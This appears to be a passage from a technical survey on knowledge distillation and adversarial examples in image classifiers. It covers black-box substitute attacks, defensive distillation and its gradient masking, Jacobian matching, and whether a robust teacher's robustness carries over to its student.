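| Photographic backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

The students' boundaries moved much closer to the teacher's on kinds of images the students had never seen. This is good evidence that matching outputs on one set of images also constrains a network on others. It is weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because moving along a plane through three digits visibly changes the image, while an adversarial perturbation usually doesn't. On the grey digits, the overlap barely changed, and with contrastive distillation it fell slightly.

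The ViT result is the hardest for this account to explain. A transformer's probabilities carry information about its decision boundary just as a ResNet's do, yet the student became no easier to fool with adversarial examples made for its teacher. The teacher's outputs alone can't determine the student's weak directions, so how the student's architecture interpolates between training images must matter too.

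### Imitation as a way to find weaknesses

If a student shares enough of its teacher's weaknesses, an outsider can find them by studying the student instead of the teacher. Researchers demonstrated this approach several years before they carefully measured how much students inherit.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested digit classifiers hosted by online services, which returned a label for each image but kept the weights private. They trained a substitute model, which is a student trained only on its teacher's top answers, and used it to make adversarial examples. One substitute started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was only 67.0% accurate, but 78.7% of its adversarial examples also fooled the MetaMind classifier it was trained to copy. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST images was 81.2% accurate,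 and 84.2% of its examples fooled the same classifier. In similar tests, 96.2% of the examples fooled Amazon's classifier and 88.9% fooled Google's.

A substitute evidently doesn't need high accuracy to produce examples that transfer to its target. On traffic signs, a substitute with 60.1% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.4% accuracy. The substitute and target can also be different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression could stand in for every type of classifier in the study except decision trees.

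These figures show that the method was practical, but not how much the imitation contributed to its success. The perturbations were large, at 0.3 of the pixel range in the MetaMind test, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The tests also lacked a comparison with a network trained on correctly labelled digits without the service's help. Adversarial examples made on such a network might have transferred about as well.

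A measurement that Papernot and colleagues offered as an explanation has the same gap. They found that the signs of the substitutes' input gradients were highly correlated with those of the original's, especially at the central pixels, where the digits are, and that the agreement grew as the substitutes trained. But their baseline was a pair of random sign patterns. Two networks trained separately to read digits would probably also agree on the central pixels, so the correlation doesn't show whether the substitutes learned from the original or only from the task.

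Imitation has a clearer advantage when a network hides its gradients. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of a classifier that reports only the most likely class. A tiny change to a picture usually leaves that class unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The classifier's adversarial examples all still work, however, and an attacker can find many of them by using a smooth imitation of it. Papernot and colleagues used such an imitation to get past defensive distillation at every temperature they tried.

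They also tested adversarially trained digit classifiers. The table gives the share of one-step adversarial examples that fooled each classifier.

| Budget in training | Budget in attack | Made on the classifier itself | Made on its substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

In the first two rows, the substitute revealed weaknesses that the classifier's own gradients did not. In the third row, the classifier resisted both attacks, though an iterated attack might have done better. A substitute helps an outsider find errors that the original classifier already makes, and is of little use when those errors are rare.

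### Students of several teachers

Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) tested in *Teach Me to Trick* whether a student of two different teachers can be used to find weaknesses that more networks share. They distilled a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 into ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. One student switched teachers every four passes through the data, and another matched both at once. The target was GoogLeNet, which had taught neither student. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that GoogLeNet misclassified and the time needed to make 10,000 of them with the iterated attack.

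| Source of the examples | One-step sign attack | Iterated attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 93% | 70 s |
| DenseNet-161 | 76% | 91% | 140 s |
| Both teachers averaged | 77% | 96% | 201 s |
| Student, alternating teachers | 86% | 95% | 33 s |
| Student, both teachers at once | 83% | 93% | 32 s |

Under the iterated attack, the students matched their teachers in a fraction of the time, mainly because a ResNet-18 is small. Under the one-step attack, they did better than either teacher. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that a student's boundary follows the target's closely near the original picture but not further away, which would favour an attack that takes a single short step. Their evidence is a plot of the boundaries around one photograph of a cat.

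Softer teacher outputs made the students less useful. When the distillation temperature rose from 1 to 5, the alternating student's success under the iterated attack fell from 95% to 85%, and success also fell in the other settings. This agrees with Mason-Williams and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature reduces how much of the teacher's behaviour the student reproduces. Adding the true labels to training had no consistent effect.

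The results are better evidence that attacks transfer easily on CIFAR-10 than that students inherit their teachers' weaknesses. The perturbations were about three times the usual budget of 8/255, and at that size even a single teacher's examples fooled GoogLeNet more than 90% of the time under the iterated attack. All the figures come from one data set and one target, and the main comparison uses the student settings that transferred best. Pradhan and colleagues also didn't test a ResNet-18 trained on labels alone, so the students' lead under the one-step attack may have nothing to do with their teachers. Small ResNets may just be good sources of transferable examples.

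## The view that matching outputs does not fix the student's derivatives

Ojha and colleagues distilled a vision transformer into a ResNet18, which learned from its teacher's outputs but did not become easier to fool with the teacher's adversarial examples. This is possible because distillation compares the two networks' outputs at the training pictures, and a function's values at separate points do not determine its slopes there. For example, the functions $0$ and $\sin(\pi x)$ are equal at every whole number, but the first has a slope of 0 there and the second has a slope of $\pi$ or $-\pi$. A student trained to match the second function at the whole numbers could learn either one.

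An attacker exploits the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its input. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the Jacobian, which is the matrix of these derivatives, has 30,720 entries at each picture (10 outputs times 3,072 input values), but the distillation loss compares only the ten outputs. The other training pictures give some information about the derivatives, but only along the directions between pictures and over distances much longer than an adversarial perturbation.

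### A linear example

A linear student copies all of its teacher's weights if the training examples vary in every direction. Suppose instead that every example has $x_2 = 0$. The teacher computes $t(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$ and the student computes $s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with the sign of the output giving the class. The squared difference between the outputs on a training example is

$$(s(x)-t(x))^2 = (w_1-1)^2x_1^2 .$$

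Training moves $w_1$ to 1. The derivative with respect to $w_2$ is zero on every example, so $w_2$ keeps whatever value it started with.

If $w_2$ started at 0.1, the trained student matches its teacher perfectly on the training data, and both output 1 at the example $(1,0)$. Lowering $x_2$ by slightly more than 0.1 makes the teacher's output negative but lowers the student's by only about 0.01. Changing the student's class takes a perturbation about ten times as large as changing the teacher's. If $w_2$ had started at $-5$, the student would also be quite sensitive to $x_2$, but in the opposite direction, so the attack on the teacher would raise the student's output to about 1.5. A student that matches its teacher perfectly on the training data can therefore be much more robust than the teacher or have a different weakness.

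Random noise removes this freedom. Add independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to both inputs, and give the same noisy example to both networks. The expected squared difference becomes

$$(w_1-1)^2(x_1^2+\sigma^2) + \sigma^2(w_2-10)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $w_2 = 10$, so the student now learns its teacher's weakness. It learns slowly, though. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and an average $x_1^2$ of 1, the error in $w_1$ halves every three steps or so, while the error in $w_2$ takes about 350.

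The teacher has to receive the noise too. If the student gets the noisy example but has to reproduce the teacher's output on the clean one, the expected squared difference is

$$(w_1-1)^2x_1^2 + \sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2) ,$$

and $w_2$ falls to 0. Noise can therefore either pass on the teacher's sensitivity or reduce the student's, depending on whether the teacher sees it.

### Noise as a way to match Jacobians

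Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that the same thing happens in general. Let $t_i$ and $s_i$ be the teacher's and student's $i$-th outputs, and let $d_i = t_i - s_i$. For a small noise vector $\xi$,

$$d_i(x+\xi) \approx d_i(x) + \xi^\top\nabla_x d_i(x) .$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms. The first is $d_i(x)^2$. The second, $2d_i(x)\,\xi^\top\nabla_x d_i(x)$, averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. The third averages to $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x d_i(x)\|^2$ because the components of the noise are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$. Adding up over the outputs gives

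$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\sum_i\big(t_i(x+\xi)-s_i(x+\xi)\big)^2 \approx \sum_i\big(t_i(x)-s_i(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i\big\|\nabla_x t_i(x)-\nabla_x s_i(x)\big\|^2 .$$

The first sum is ordinary distillation with a squared error, and the second is the mismatch between the two Jacobians. So distillation on noisy inputs is, to first order, distillation plus Jacobian matching.

Srinivas and Fleuret give the error in this formula as order $\sigma^4$, but this can be relied on only where both networks are linear over the range of the noise. For curved functions, the second-order part of the expansion adds another term of order $\sigma^2$, but it is proportional to $d_i(x)$, so it shrinks as the student's outputs approach the teacher's.

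The idea of matching derivatives directly is older than the equivalence with noise. Wang and others used the Jacobian in distillation in 2016. In 2017, Czarnecki and others trained networks on derivatives as well as outputs and called the method Sobolev training. These earlier methods chose the loss for comparing derivatives ad hoc, and the equivalence provided a principled choice.

To test the method, Srinivas and Fleuret distilled a nine-layer CIFAR-100 network with 64.78% accuracy into a four-layer one. They trained the student on between 1 and 500 pictures per class (500 is the full training set). Computing a full Jacobian takes a lot of computation, so they matched only the derivatives of the correct class's output. The table gives the student's test accuracy.

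| Training pictures per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 5.69% | 13.9% | 20.03% | 44.92% | 54.28% |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 12.13% | 26.97% | 33.92% | 50.92% | 56.65% |
| Labels, outputs and derivatives | 13.78% | 33.39% | 39.55% | 52.43% | 54.57% |

With 5 or 10 pictures per class, matching the teacher's derivatives adds about 6 points of accuracy, so they contain information about the teacher that its outputs on those pictures do not. With the full data set, matching them lowers accuracy by 2 points, or by 5 when training uses no labels. This may be because many of a standard teacher's derivatives point off the data manifold, where they do not help with classification, and a small student has to give up some accuracy to fit them.

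Deep students may also fail to learn the derivatives at all. In a second experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet to teach a nine-layer network to recognise indoor scenes. The optimiser could not reduce the mismatch between the output Jacobians. When they tried to match the derivatives of activations inside the networks instead, the mismatch fell by 25.88% at the earliest layer they tested but by only 1.25% at the latest. They suspect that the training signal for derivatives fades as it passes back through many layers.

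These experiments measure accuracy. They didn't test the students on adversarial examples made by attacking the teachers, so they don't show whether a student with matched derivatives is easier to fool with such examples. Srinivas and Fleuret did test resistance to random noise, in networks trained with a penalty on the size of their own derivatives. Adding noise to the student's input alone amounts to such a penalty. The penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 under strong noise from 17.69% to 44.96%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.4 points. Weight decay would also shrink $w_2$ in the linear example, but here it lowered accuracy under the same noise to 13.76%.

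### How closely students match their teachers

The linear example assumes that the student matches its teacher on all the training data, but real students often do not. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often a student and its teacher choose the same class. They trained most students on the teacher's outputs without labels, so that no other training target would make the two disagree.

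On an easy task, a student network agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. The teacher was a small digit classifier trained on only 200 MNIST images. The student had the same architecture and was distilled from the teacher using the full MNIST training set and up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters.

Matching the teacher's outputs worked much less well on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-56 student agreed with a ResNet-56 teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 extra generated images. When the teacher was an average of five ResNet-56 networks, the best of many ways of altering the training images raised agreement only to 86%. Larger students did hardly any better. Agreement was also low for VGG networks, on ImageNet and in a text classification task.

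Much of this agreement comes from accuracy rather than imitation, because two accurate networks agree on most inputs by both being right. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues distilled other students from an independent teacher in the same way and compared them with the original teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as its own students did.

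Agreement may be low because the training pictures don't determine the teacher's function, as in the linear example, or because the optimiser fails to fit the teacher even on those pictures. Stanton and colleagues found signs of both but attribute the low agreement mainly to the optimiser. With only the usual flips and crops, their ResNet-56 students matched the teacher almost perfectly on the training pictures, but agreement on test pictures reached only 84.5%. Adding more varied pictures gives the student more information about the teacher's function, but it also makes the fit worse. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only about 60% of the altered training pictures.

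Longer training hardly improves the student's agreement with the teacher. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on 78.95% of training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83.3% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training reached this solution only when the student's starting weights were a mixture containing enough of the teacher's final weights. A mixture with 37.5% of the teacher's weights was enough, but 25% was too little.

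Stanton and colleagues found that adding noise to the pictures made students less accurate and lowered their agreement with the teacher, although the theory suggests that noise should help. The finding is compatible with the theory because the formula describes the minimum of the loss, which the optimiser did not reach. The term that would transfer derivatives also has a small weight, $\sigma^2$, and raising $\sigma$ makes the outputs harder to match.

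This helps explain why students inherit their teachers' weaknesses only to a limited degree. A student whose predictions differ from its teacher's on one ordinary test picture in six can easily have different derivatives too. However, low agreement does not rule out inheritance, since the two networks could still have similar derivatives wherever their predictions agree.

### Which agreement comes from the teacher

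Mason-Williams and colleagues used stricter controls to find out what distillation adds. They mainly studied students with the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher, and compared them with two other networks:

- An independent network had the same starting weights as the teacher but saw the training data in a different order.
- In random control distillation, the student had the usual labels and a distillation term, but the "teacher" gave every class the same probability. This term contains no information about any picture, and the method amounts to label smoothing, a common way of making a network less confident.

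In the study, knowledge counted as transferred only if the student resembled the real teacher significantly more than both controls did on most similarity measures. The study covered images, audio and text, and included more than 4,000 trained networks. Random control distillation often improved accuracy and loss more than distillation from the real teacher did, so a student can benefit from distillation without learning much about its teacher.

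Students picked up their teacher's errors more readily than its correct answers, and this tendency grew stronger as the distillation term received more weight. In a targeted test, students also reliably copied specific errors from their teachers. This copying matters for adversarial examples because the teacher gets those wrong too, although the main comparison used ordinary test inputs.

The two studies agree that imitation is weaker than the name "distillation" suggests, but they conflict on two points, the first of which is temperature. Stanton and colleagues got closer agreement at a temperature of 4 than at 1, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a higher temperature significantly reduces transfer. Their losses also differ. Stanton and colleagues multiply the distillation term by $T^2$ and leave out the labels. The loss that Mason-Williams and colleagues give includes the labels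 and has no factor of $T^2$, so at a temperature of 4 the teacher's influence on training falls to roughly a sixteenth, which may partly explain the reduced transfer.

They also disagree about whether closer imitation is desirable. Stanton and colleagues consider it the obvious way to close the gap between a small student and a much better teacher. In their experiments with teachers made up of several networks, closer agreement sometimes went with higher accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that closer imitation mostly copies errors. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

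### Defensive distillation

If matching outputs does not fix the student's derivatives, distillation should not reliably make a network less sensitive. For a short time, though, it seemed to reduce sensitivity dramatically. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, which Ross and Doshi-Velez later tested. The method trains two networks at the same high temperature $T$, the first on the labels and the second on the first one's softened probabilities, and returns the temperature to 1 after training.

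Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixel values by a large amount. The attack uses the network's Jacobian to choose which values to change, and it changes at most 112. The table shows how often the attack made the network output the attacker's chosen label.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
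| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points, but the gradients almost disappeared. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 without distillation.

In the row for a temperature of 1, the second network still learns from the first one's probabilities, but the attack works about as well as before. This shows that the protection comes from the high temperature, not the imitation. Papernot and colleagues credited the protection partly to the information about similar classes in those probabilities. As evidence, they noted that the attack still succeeded 86% of the time after training on uniformly softened labels. But that training apparently also lacked the high temperature, so the comparison does not separate the two causes.

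### Why the gradient disappeared

Papernot and colleagues explained the protection with the derivative of the softmax. If $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ at temperature $T$ and $z_i$ is its logit, then

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right) .$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes these derivatives smaller. They expected the weights to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature was set back to 1, but acknowledged that the argument needed further formal analysis.

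The argument fails because the logits do not stay fixed. The training loss depends only on $z/T$, so a network trained at a temperature of 100 can reach the same loss as an ordinary one by making its logits 100 times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, where the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 after distillation at a temperature of 100. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax saturates, giving one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds them to zero. The gradient then rounds to zero as well.

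An example with two classes shows why this does not protect the network. Suppose the right class leads by 3 in an ordinary network's logits, and the lead shrinks steadily as an attacker moves the picture towards the decision boundary. In the distilled network the lead is 300 but shrinks 100 times as fast, so it reaches zero at the same point. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for a lead of $m$.

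| Distance moved, as a share of the distance to the boundary | Loss, ordinary network | Loss, distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | $5\times10^{-131}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | $7\times10^{-66}$ |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1.70 | 150 |

Both networks change their answer at the same point. The distilled network's loss is flat around the original picture, then rises steeply near the decision boundary. The first-order rule uses only the slope at the original picture, so it would predict no damage from any small perturbation.

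Ordinary distillation does not have this side effect. Its teacher is trained at a temperature of 1 and has logits of ordinary size. Distillation then divides both networks' logits by the same $T$, so the student learns to match the teacher's logits rather than multiples of them.

### Attacks that avoid the saturated softmax

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack on MNIST by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the derivatives and making two smaller changes. On the distilled network, the new attack produced the chosen label for 96.4% of images and altered 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not quite fair because they had adjusted the attack for the distilled network.

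An attack can also use the logits directly, but the original way of doing so was unreliable because it gave equal importance to every change in a logit. For example, the attack might reject a useful pixel because it raises the logit of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90, even though the probability of that class stays practically zero. Larger logits make such mistakes worse.

In their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner used a better objective. For a target class $c$, their attack looks for a small perturbation that also lowers

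$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne c} z_i(x') - z_c(x'),\; -\kappa\Big) .$$

The inner difference is how far the target's logit is behind the highest of the others. It does not pass through the softmax, so it cannot saturate. The number $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target's logit should end up. Versions of this attack for three measures of the size of the change succeeded on every image, with and without defensive distillation. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen target class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

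| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels altered | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to one value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence adds almost no value. That is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where two of the three measures rose by about 80%, but the largest change of 0.023, or about 6/255, is still within the usual limit of 8/255. The training temperature does not seem to explain the increase, since its correlation with the average length of the perturbation on MNIST was −0.05.

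Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fool a distilled one, which confirms that the distilled network still has the weaknesses. On MNIST, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that nearly all of these examples transferred to another ordinary network once the attack's confidence parameter $\kappa$ reached about 20, and that transfer to a distilled network reached 100% at $\kappa = 40$.

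Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker, but adversarial examples still exist close to the original inputs. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) both describe defensive distillation this way. Dividing the logits by $T$ restores the gradient, but the fast gradient sign method still works poorly on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

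A small measured gradient does not prove that a network has low sensitivity, and a student with a smaller gradient than its teacher is not necessarily less sensitive. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 can make its loss gradient vanish without moving any decision boundary. A better first-order measure is the difference between the predicted class's logit and another class's logit, divided by the length of that difference's gradient with respect to the input. This ratio estimates the Euclidean distance to the boundary between the two classes, and multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change it.

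## Whether robustness passes from a robust teacher to its student

A robust teacher allows a clearer test of inheritance than an ordinary one. A student trained independently of the teacher already shares many of an ordinary teacher's weaknesses, but it has almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attacks with a budget of 8/255 is about zero, so a distilled student that scores well above zero must have gained some of that accuracy from distillation.

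### Matching outputs on clean pictures

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues ran this test in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. The teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet18, and the student was a MobileNetV2 with about a fifth as many parameters. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs on clean CIFAR-10 images, without labels. Under a 20-step gradient attack, the student had 38.21% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 44.46%. When the teacher was a standard ResNet18, the student had 0.0% accuracy under the same attack.

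Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They also distilled into a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. Their teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. The teacher had 56.68% robust accuracy and the student only 5.97%. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 taught by a robust ResNet50 had 1.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.003 (less than 1/255), no better than an independent student's 2.0%.

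The main difference is that Shao and colleagues gave the label term and the distillation term equal weight, while Goldblum and colleagues left the label term out. When Goldblum's group put it back, most of the robustness disappeared. The table gives their results for MobileNetV2 students at a budget of 8/255.

| Teacher | Weight on labels | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust |
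|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarial | 0 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| ResNet18, adversarial | 0.01 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| ResNet18, adversarial | 0.05 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 91.58% | 9.65% |
| ResNet18, adversarial | 0.5 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 92.14% | 2.73% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 0 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| WideResNet, adversarial | 0 | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |

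With equal weights, the student is less robust than Shao's, so the two studies agree where their set-ups match. Temperature explains little of the gap. When trained without labels, the ResNet18 teacher's student scored 35.44% at a temperature of 1, the value Shao's group used, and 38.65% at 100.

The last row needs another explanation, because that student had no labels and its teacher was about as robust as the ResNet18. The student classified clean test pictures much better than its teacher. The large teacher had probably fitted its training pictures so closely that its outputs for them were almost plain labels, in which case the student was in effect learning from labels. Throughout the table, the student's robustness falls as its clean accuracy rises above the teacher's.

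### Why labels remove the robustness

Ilyas and colleagues' theory of fragile patterns predicts this. A robust teacher makes little use of such patterns, so they do little to predict its outputs. The patterns still predict the labels, so a label term rewards the student for learning them.

For a linear student trained with squared errors, one can work out the effect exactly. Suppose the student minimises the average of

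$$\lambda\,(s(x)-t(x))^2 + (1-\lambda)\,(s(x)-y)^2 ,$$

and the data vary in every direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_s = \lambda\,w_t + (1-\lambda)\,w_y ,$$

where $w_t$ contains the teacher's weights and $w_y$ the weights that fit the labels best. In the earlier Gaussian example with two inputs, $w_y$ is $(0.17,\ 3.33)$, which relies mostly on the fragile second input. Take a robust teacher with weights $(0.5,\ 0.5)$.

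| Weight on labels | Student's weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a perturbation of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 88.4% | 68.8% |
| 0.1 | (0.47, 0.78) | 90.6% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | (0.33, 1.92) | 96.9% | 25.3% |
| 1 | (0.17, 3.33) | 98.7% | 1.2% |

The real networks also lose robustness as they gain clean accuracy, but much more abruptly. A label weight of only 0.01 lowered the MobileNetV2's robust accuracy by ten points.

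Clean outputs therefore matter more than the argument about derivatives suggests. They affect which patterns are useful for a deep student to learn, even though they don't determine its slopes. More clean pictures help a little. The student of the robust ResNet18 scored 38.21% with flipped and cropped copies of the training pictures and 32.05% without them. Adding adversarial examples made on the teacher raised the score only to 38.33%, so they gave this student little that it couldn't already get from the teacher's outputs on clean pictures.

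The results also bear on whether students inherit their teachers' weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues found only modest inheritance, but they always trained their students on labels as well as the teacher's outputs, usually with much more weight on the labels. Their experiment is worth repeating without labels, though the difference might be small because an ordinary teacher's outputs on its training pictures are already close to the labels.

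### Matching input gradients

Shao and colleagues proposed to recover the lost robustness by matching derivatives. With $p$ and $q$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities, their method, input gradient alignment, minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}(y,q) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \beta\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,q) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,p)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The method needs no attacked pictures, and it compares one gradient per picture instead of the whole Jacobian. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack at three budgets.

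| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, WideResNet | 84.92% | 82.36% | 72.28% | 56.68% |
| Independent MobileNetV2 | 91.82% | 7.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Student, outputs only | 92.56% | 42.74% | 12.55% | 5.97% |
| Student, outputs and gradients | 93.03% | 60.68% | 30.16% | 17.81% |

At 8/255, alignment triples the student's robust accuracy without lowering its clean accuracy, but the student is still less than a third as robust as its teacher. Shao and colleagues' claim that ordinary distillation fails to preserve robustness is too strong, because at 1/255 matching outputs raised accuracy from 7.43% to 42.74%, even with equal weight on the labels.

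On ImageNet, alignment raised the ResNet18 student's accuracy from 1.5% to 37.5% under a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.003, tested on 1,000 images. The teacher scored 59.4%. AutoAttack reduced the student's accuracy to 31.9%. The gain here came with a large drop in clean accuracy, from 66.3% to 54.2%, and it shrank quickly as the attack budget grew. At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, the student scored 9.2% and the teacher 49.0%.

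A vision transformer that had already had standard training did better as a student. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned it with the robust ResNet50 as teacher, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.003 rose from 6.0% to 32.6%, and its clean accuracy stayed at about 77.7%.

Some of these gains may not come from the teacher's robustness. The same kind of transformer had a robust accuracy of only 6.0%, but a ResNet18 that learned from it through gradient alignment scored 25.0%. The student can't have inherited robustness that its teacher lacked. If the teacher's gradients were smaller than those a ResNet18 normally develops, matching them would have acted partly as a gradient penalty, like the one Ross and Doshi-Velez tested. Training a student to bring its gradients to zero, instead of matching the teacher's, would show how much the teacher contributes, but the study didn't include this control.

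### The proof for gradient alignment

Shao and colleagues also prove that an aligned student is at least as robust as its teacher. The proof assumes that the student's total loss is exactly zero on every example and that both networks are linear throughout the region around each example where the teacher keeps its answer. If the networks' outputs and gradients agree at the example, this linearity makes their outputs agree throughout the region, so the student keeps its answer too.

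The assumption of a perfect student undermines the proof. A cross-entropy of zero requires a probability of exactly 1 on the right class, which finite logits cannot produce. If both networks did assign that probability, their loss gradients would be zero, because each gradient is a sum over the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. Aligning the gradients would then achieve nothing. A later step of the proof also requires the wrong-class probabilities to be nonzero.

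Leaving out the label term removes the contradiction, but not the whole problem. Matching one weighted sum of class gradients does not match each class gradient. Suppose that three classes have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, that class 1 is right, and that the input can move along a single line. For the teacher, the logits of classes 2 and 3 each gain on that of class 1 at a rate of 1. For the student, class 2 gains at a rate of 11 and class 3 loses ground at a rate of 9. The loss gradients are equal:

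$$0.1\times1 + 0.1\times1 = 0.1\times11 + 0.1\times(-9) = 0.2 .$$

Class 1 leads by $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The teacher's prediction changes after a step of 2.08, and the student's after a step of only 0.19. With two classes there is only one difference between logits, so the argument does hold once the label term is removed.

A second theorem needs neither assumption. For any perturbation within the budget, the student's loss differs from the teacher's by at most

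$$\gamma_s + \gamma_t + L_s(x) + L_t(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_s - \nabla_x L_t\| ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest error of the first-order rule for each network within the budget. The bound is valid but too loose to guarantee a prediction. For the aligned CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, $\gamma_s$ averages 4.9 and the gradient term about 1.0, while a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of only 2.3. The measurements are still informative. Alignment halved $\gamma_s$, from 10.3 to 4.9, and cut the gradient mismatch from 1.96 to 0.59, so the student became more nearly linear as well as closer to its teacher.

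### Looser and indirect matching

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, asked only that the student's gradients look like a robust network's. They added a discriminator $D$, a small network that tries to tell the teacher's gradients $g_t$ from the student's gradients $g_s$, and trained the student to fool it. The student minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,q) + \lambda_{\text{diff}}\,\|g_s-g_t\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(g_t) + \log(1-D(g_s))\big] .$$

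In one experiment, a robust CIFAR-10 network with its last layer retrained for CIFAR-100 was the teacher for a CIFAR-100 student. The student's accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255 was 21.7%, close to the 23.5% of a network adversarially trained from scratch. Accuracy under attack was 3.9% without the discriminator, which compares the general look of the gradients, and 16.0% without the squared difference, which compares their values at each pixel. The general look therefore mattered more. The discriminator again lowered clean accuracy, from 78.4% to 62.4%.

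The most surprising student learned CIFAR-10 from a robust classifier of handwritten digits, which was given the photographs cropped and in grey. The student scored 43.5%, while an adversarially trained network scored 45.9%. The digit classifier itself, even with its last layer retrained for longer, correctly classified only 33.4% of clean photographs and 0.12% of attacked ones. The student therefore can't have copied a robust way of recognising photographs from it, but may have learned to avoid noisy gradients in general.

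The 43.5% is probably too high as well. The student's accuracy was 63.6% after 5 attack steps and was still falling steeply at 20, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy had almost levelled off. A student taught by a robust Tiny-ImageNet classifier gives more reliable evidence, because it scored 43.0% after 100 steps, compared with 45.3% for adversarial training. None of these tests used AutoAttack.

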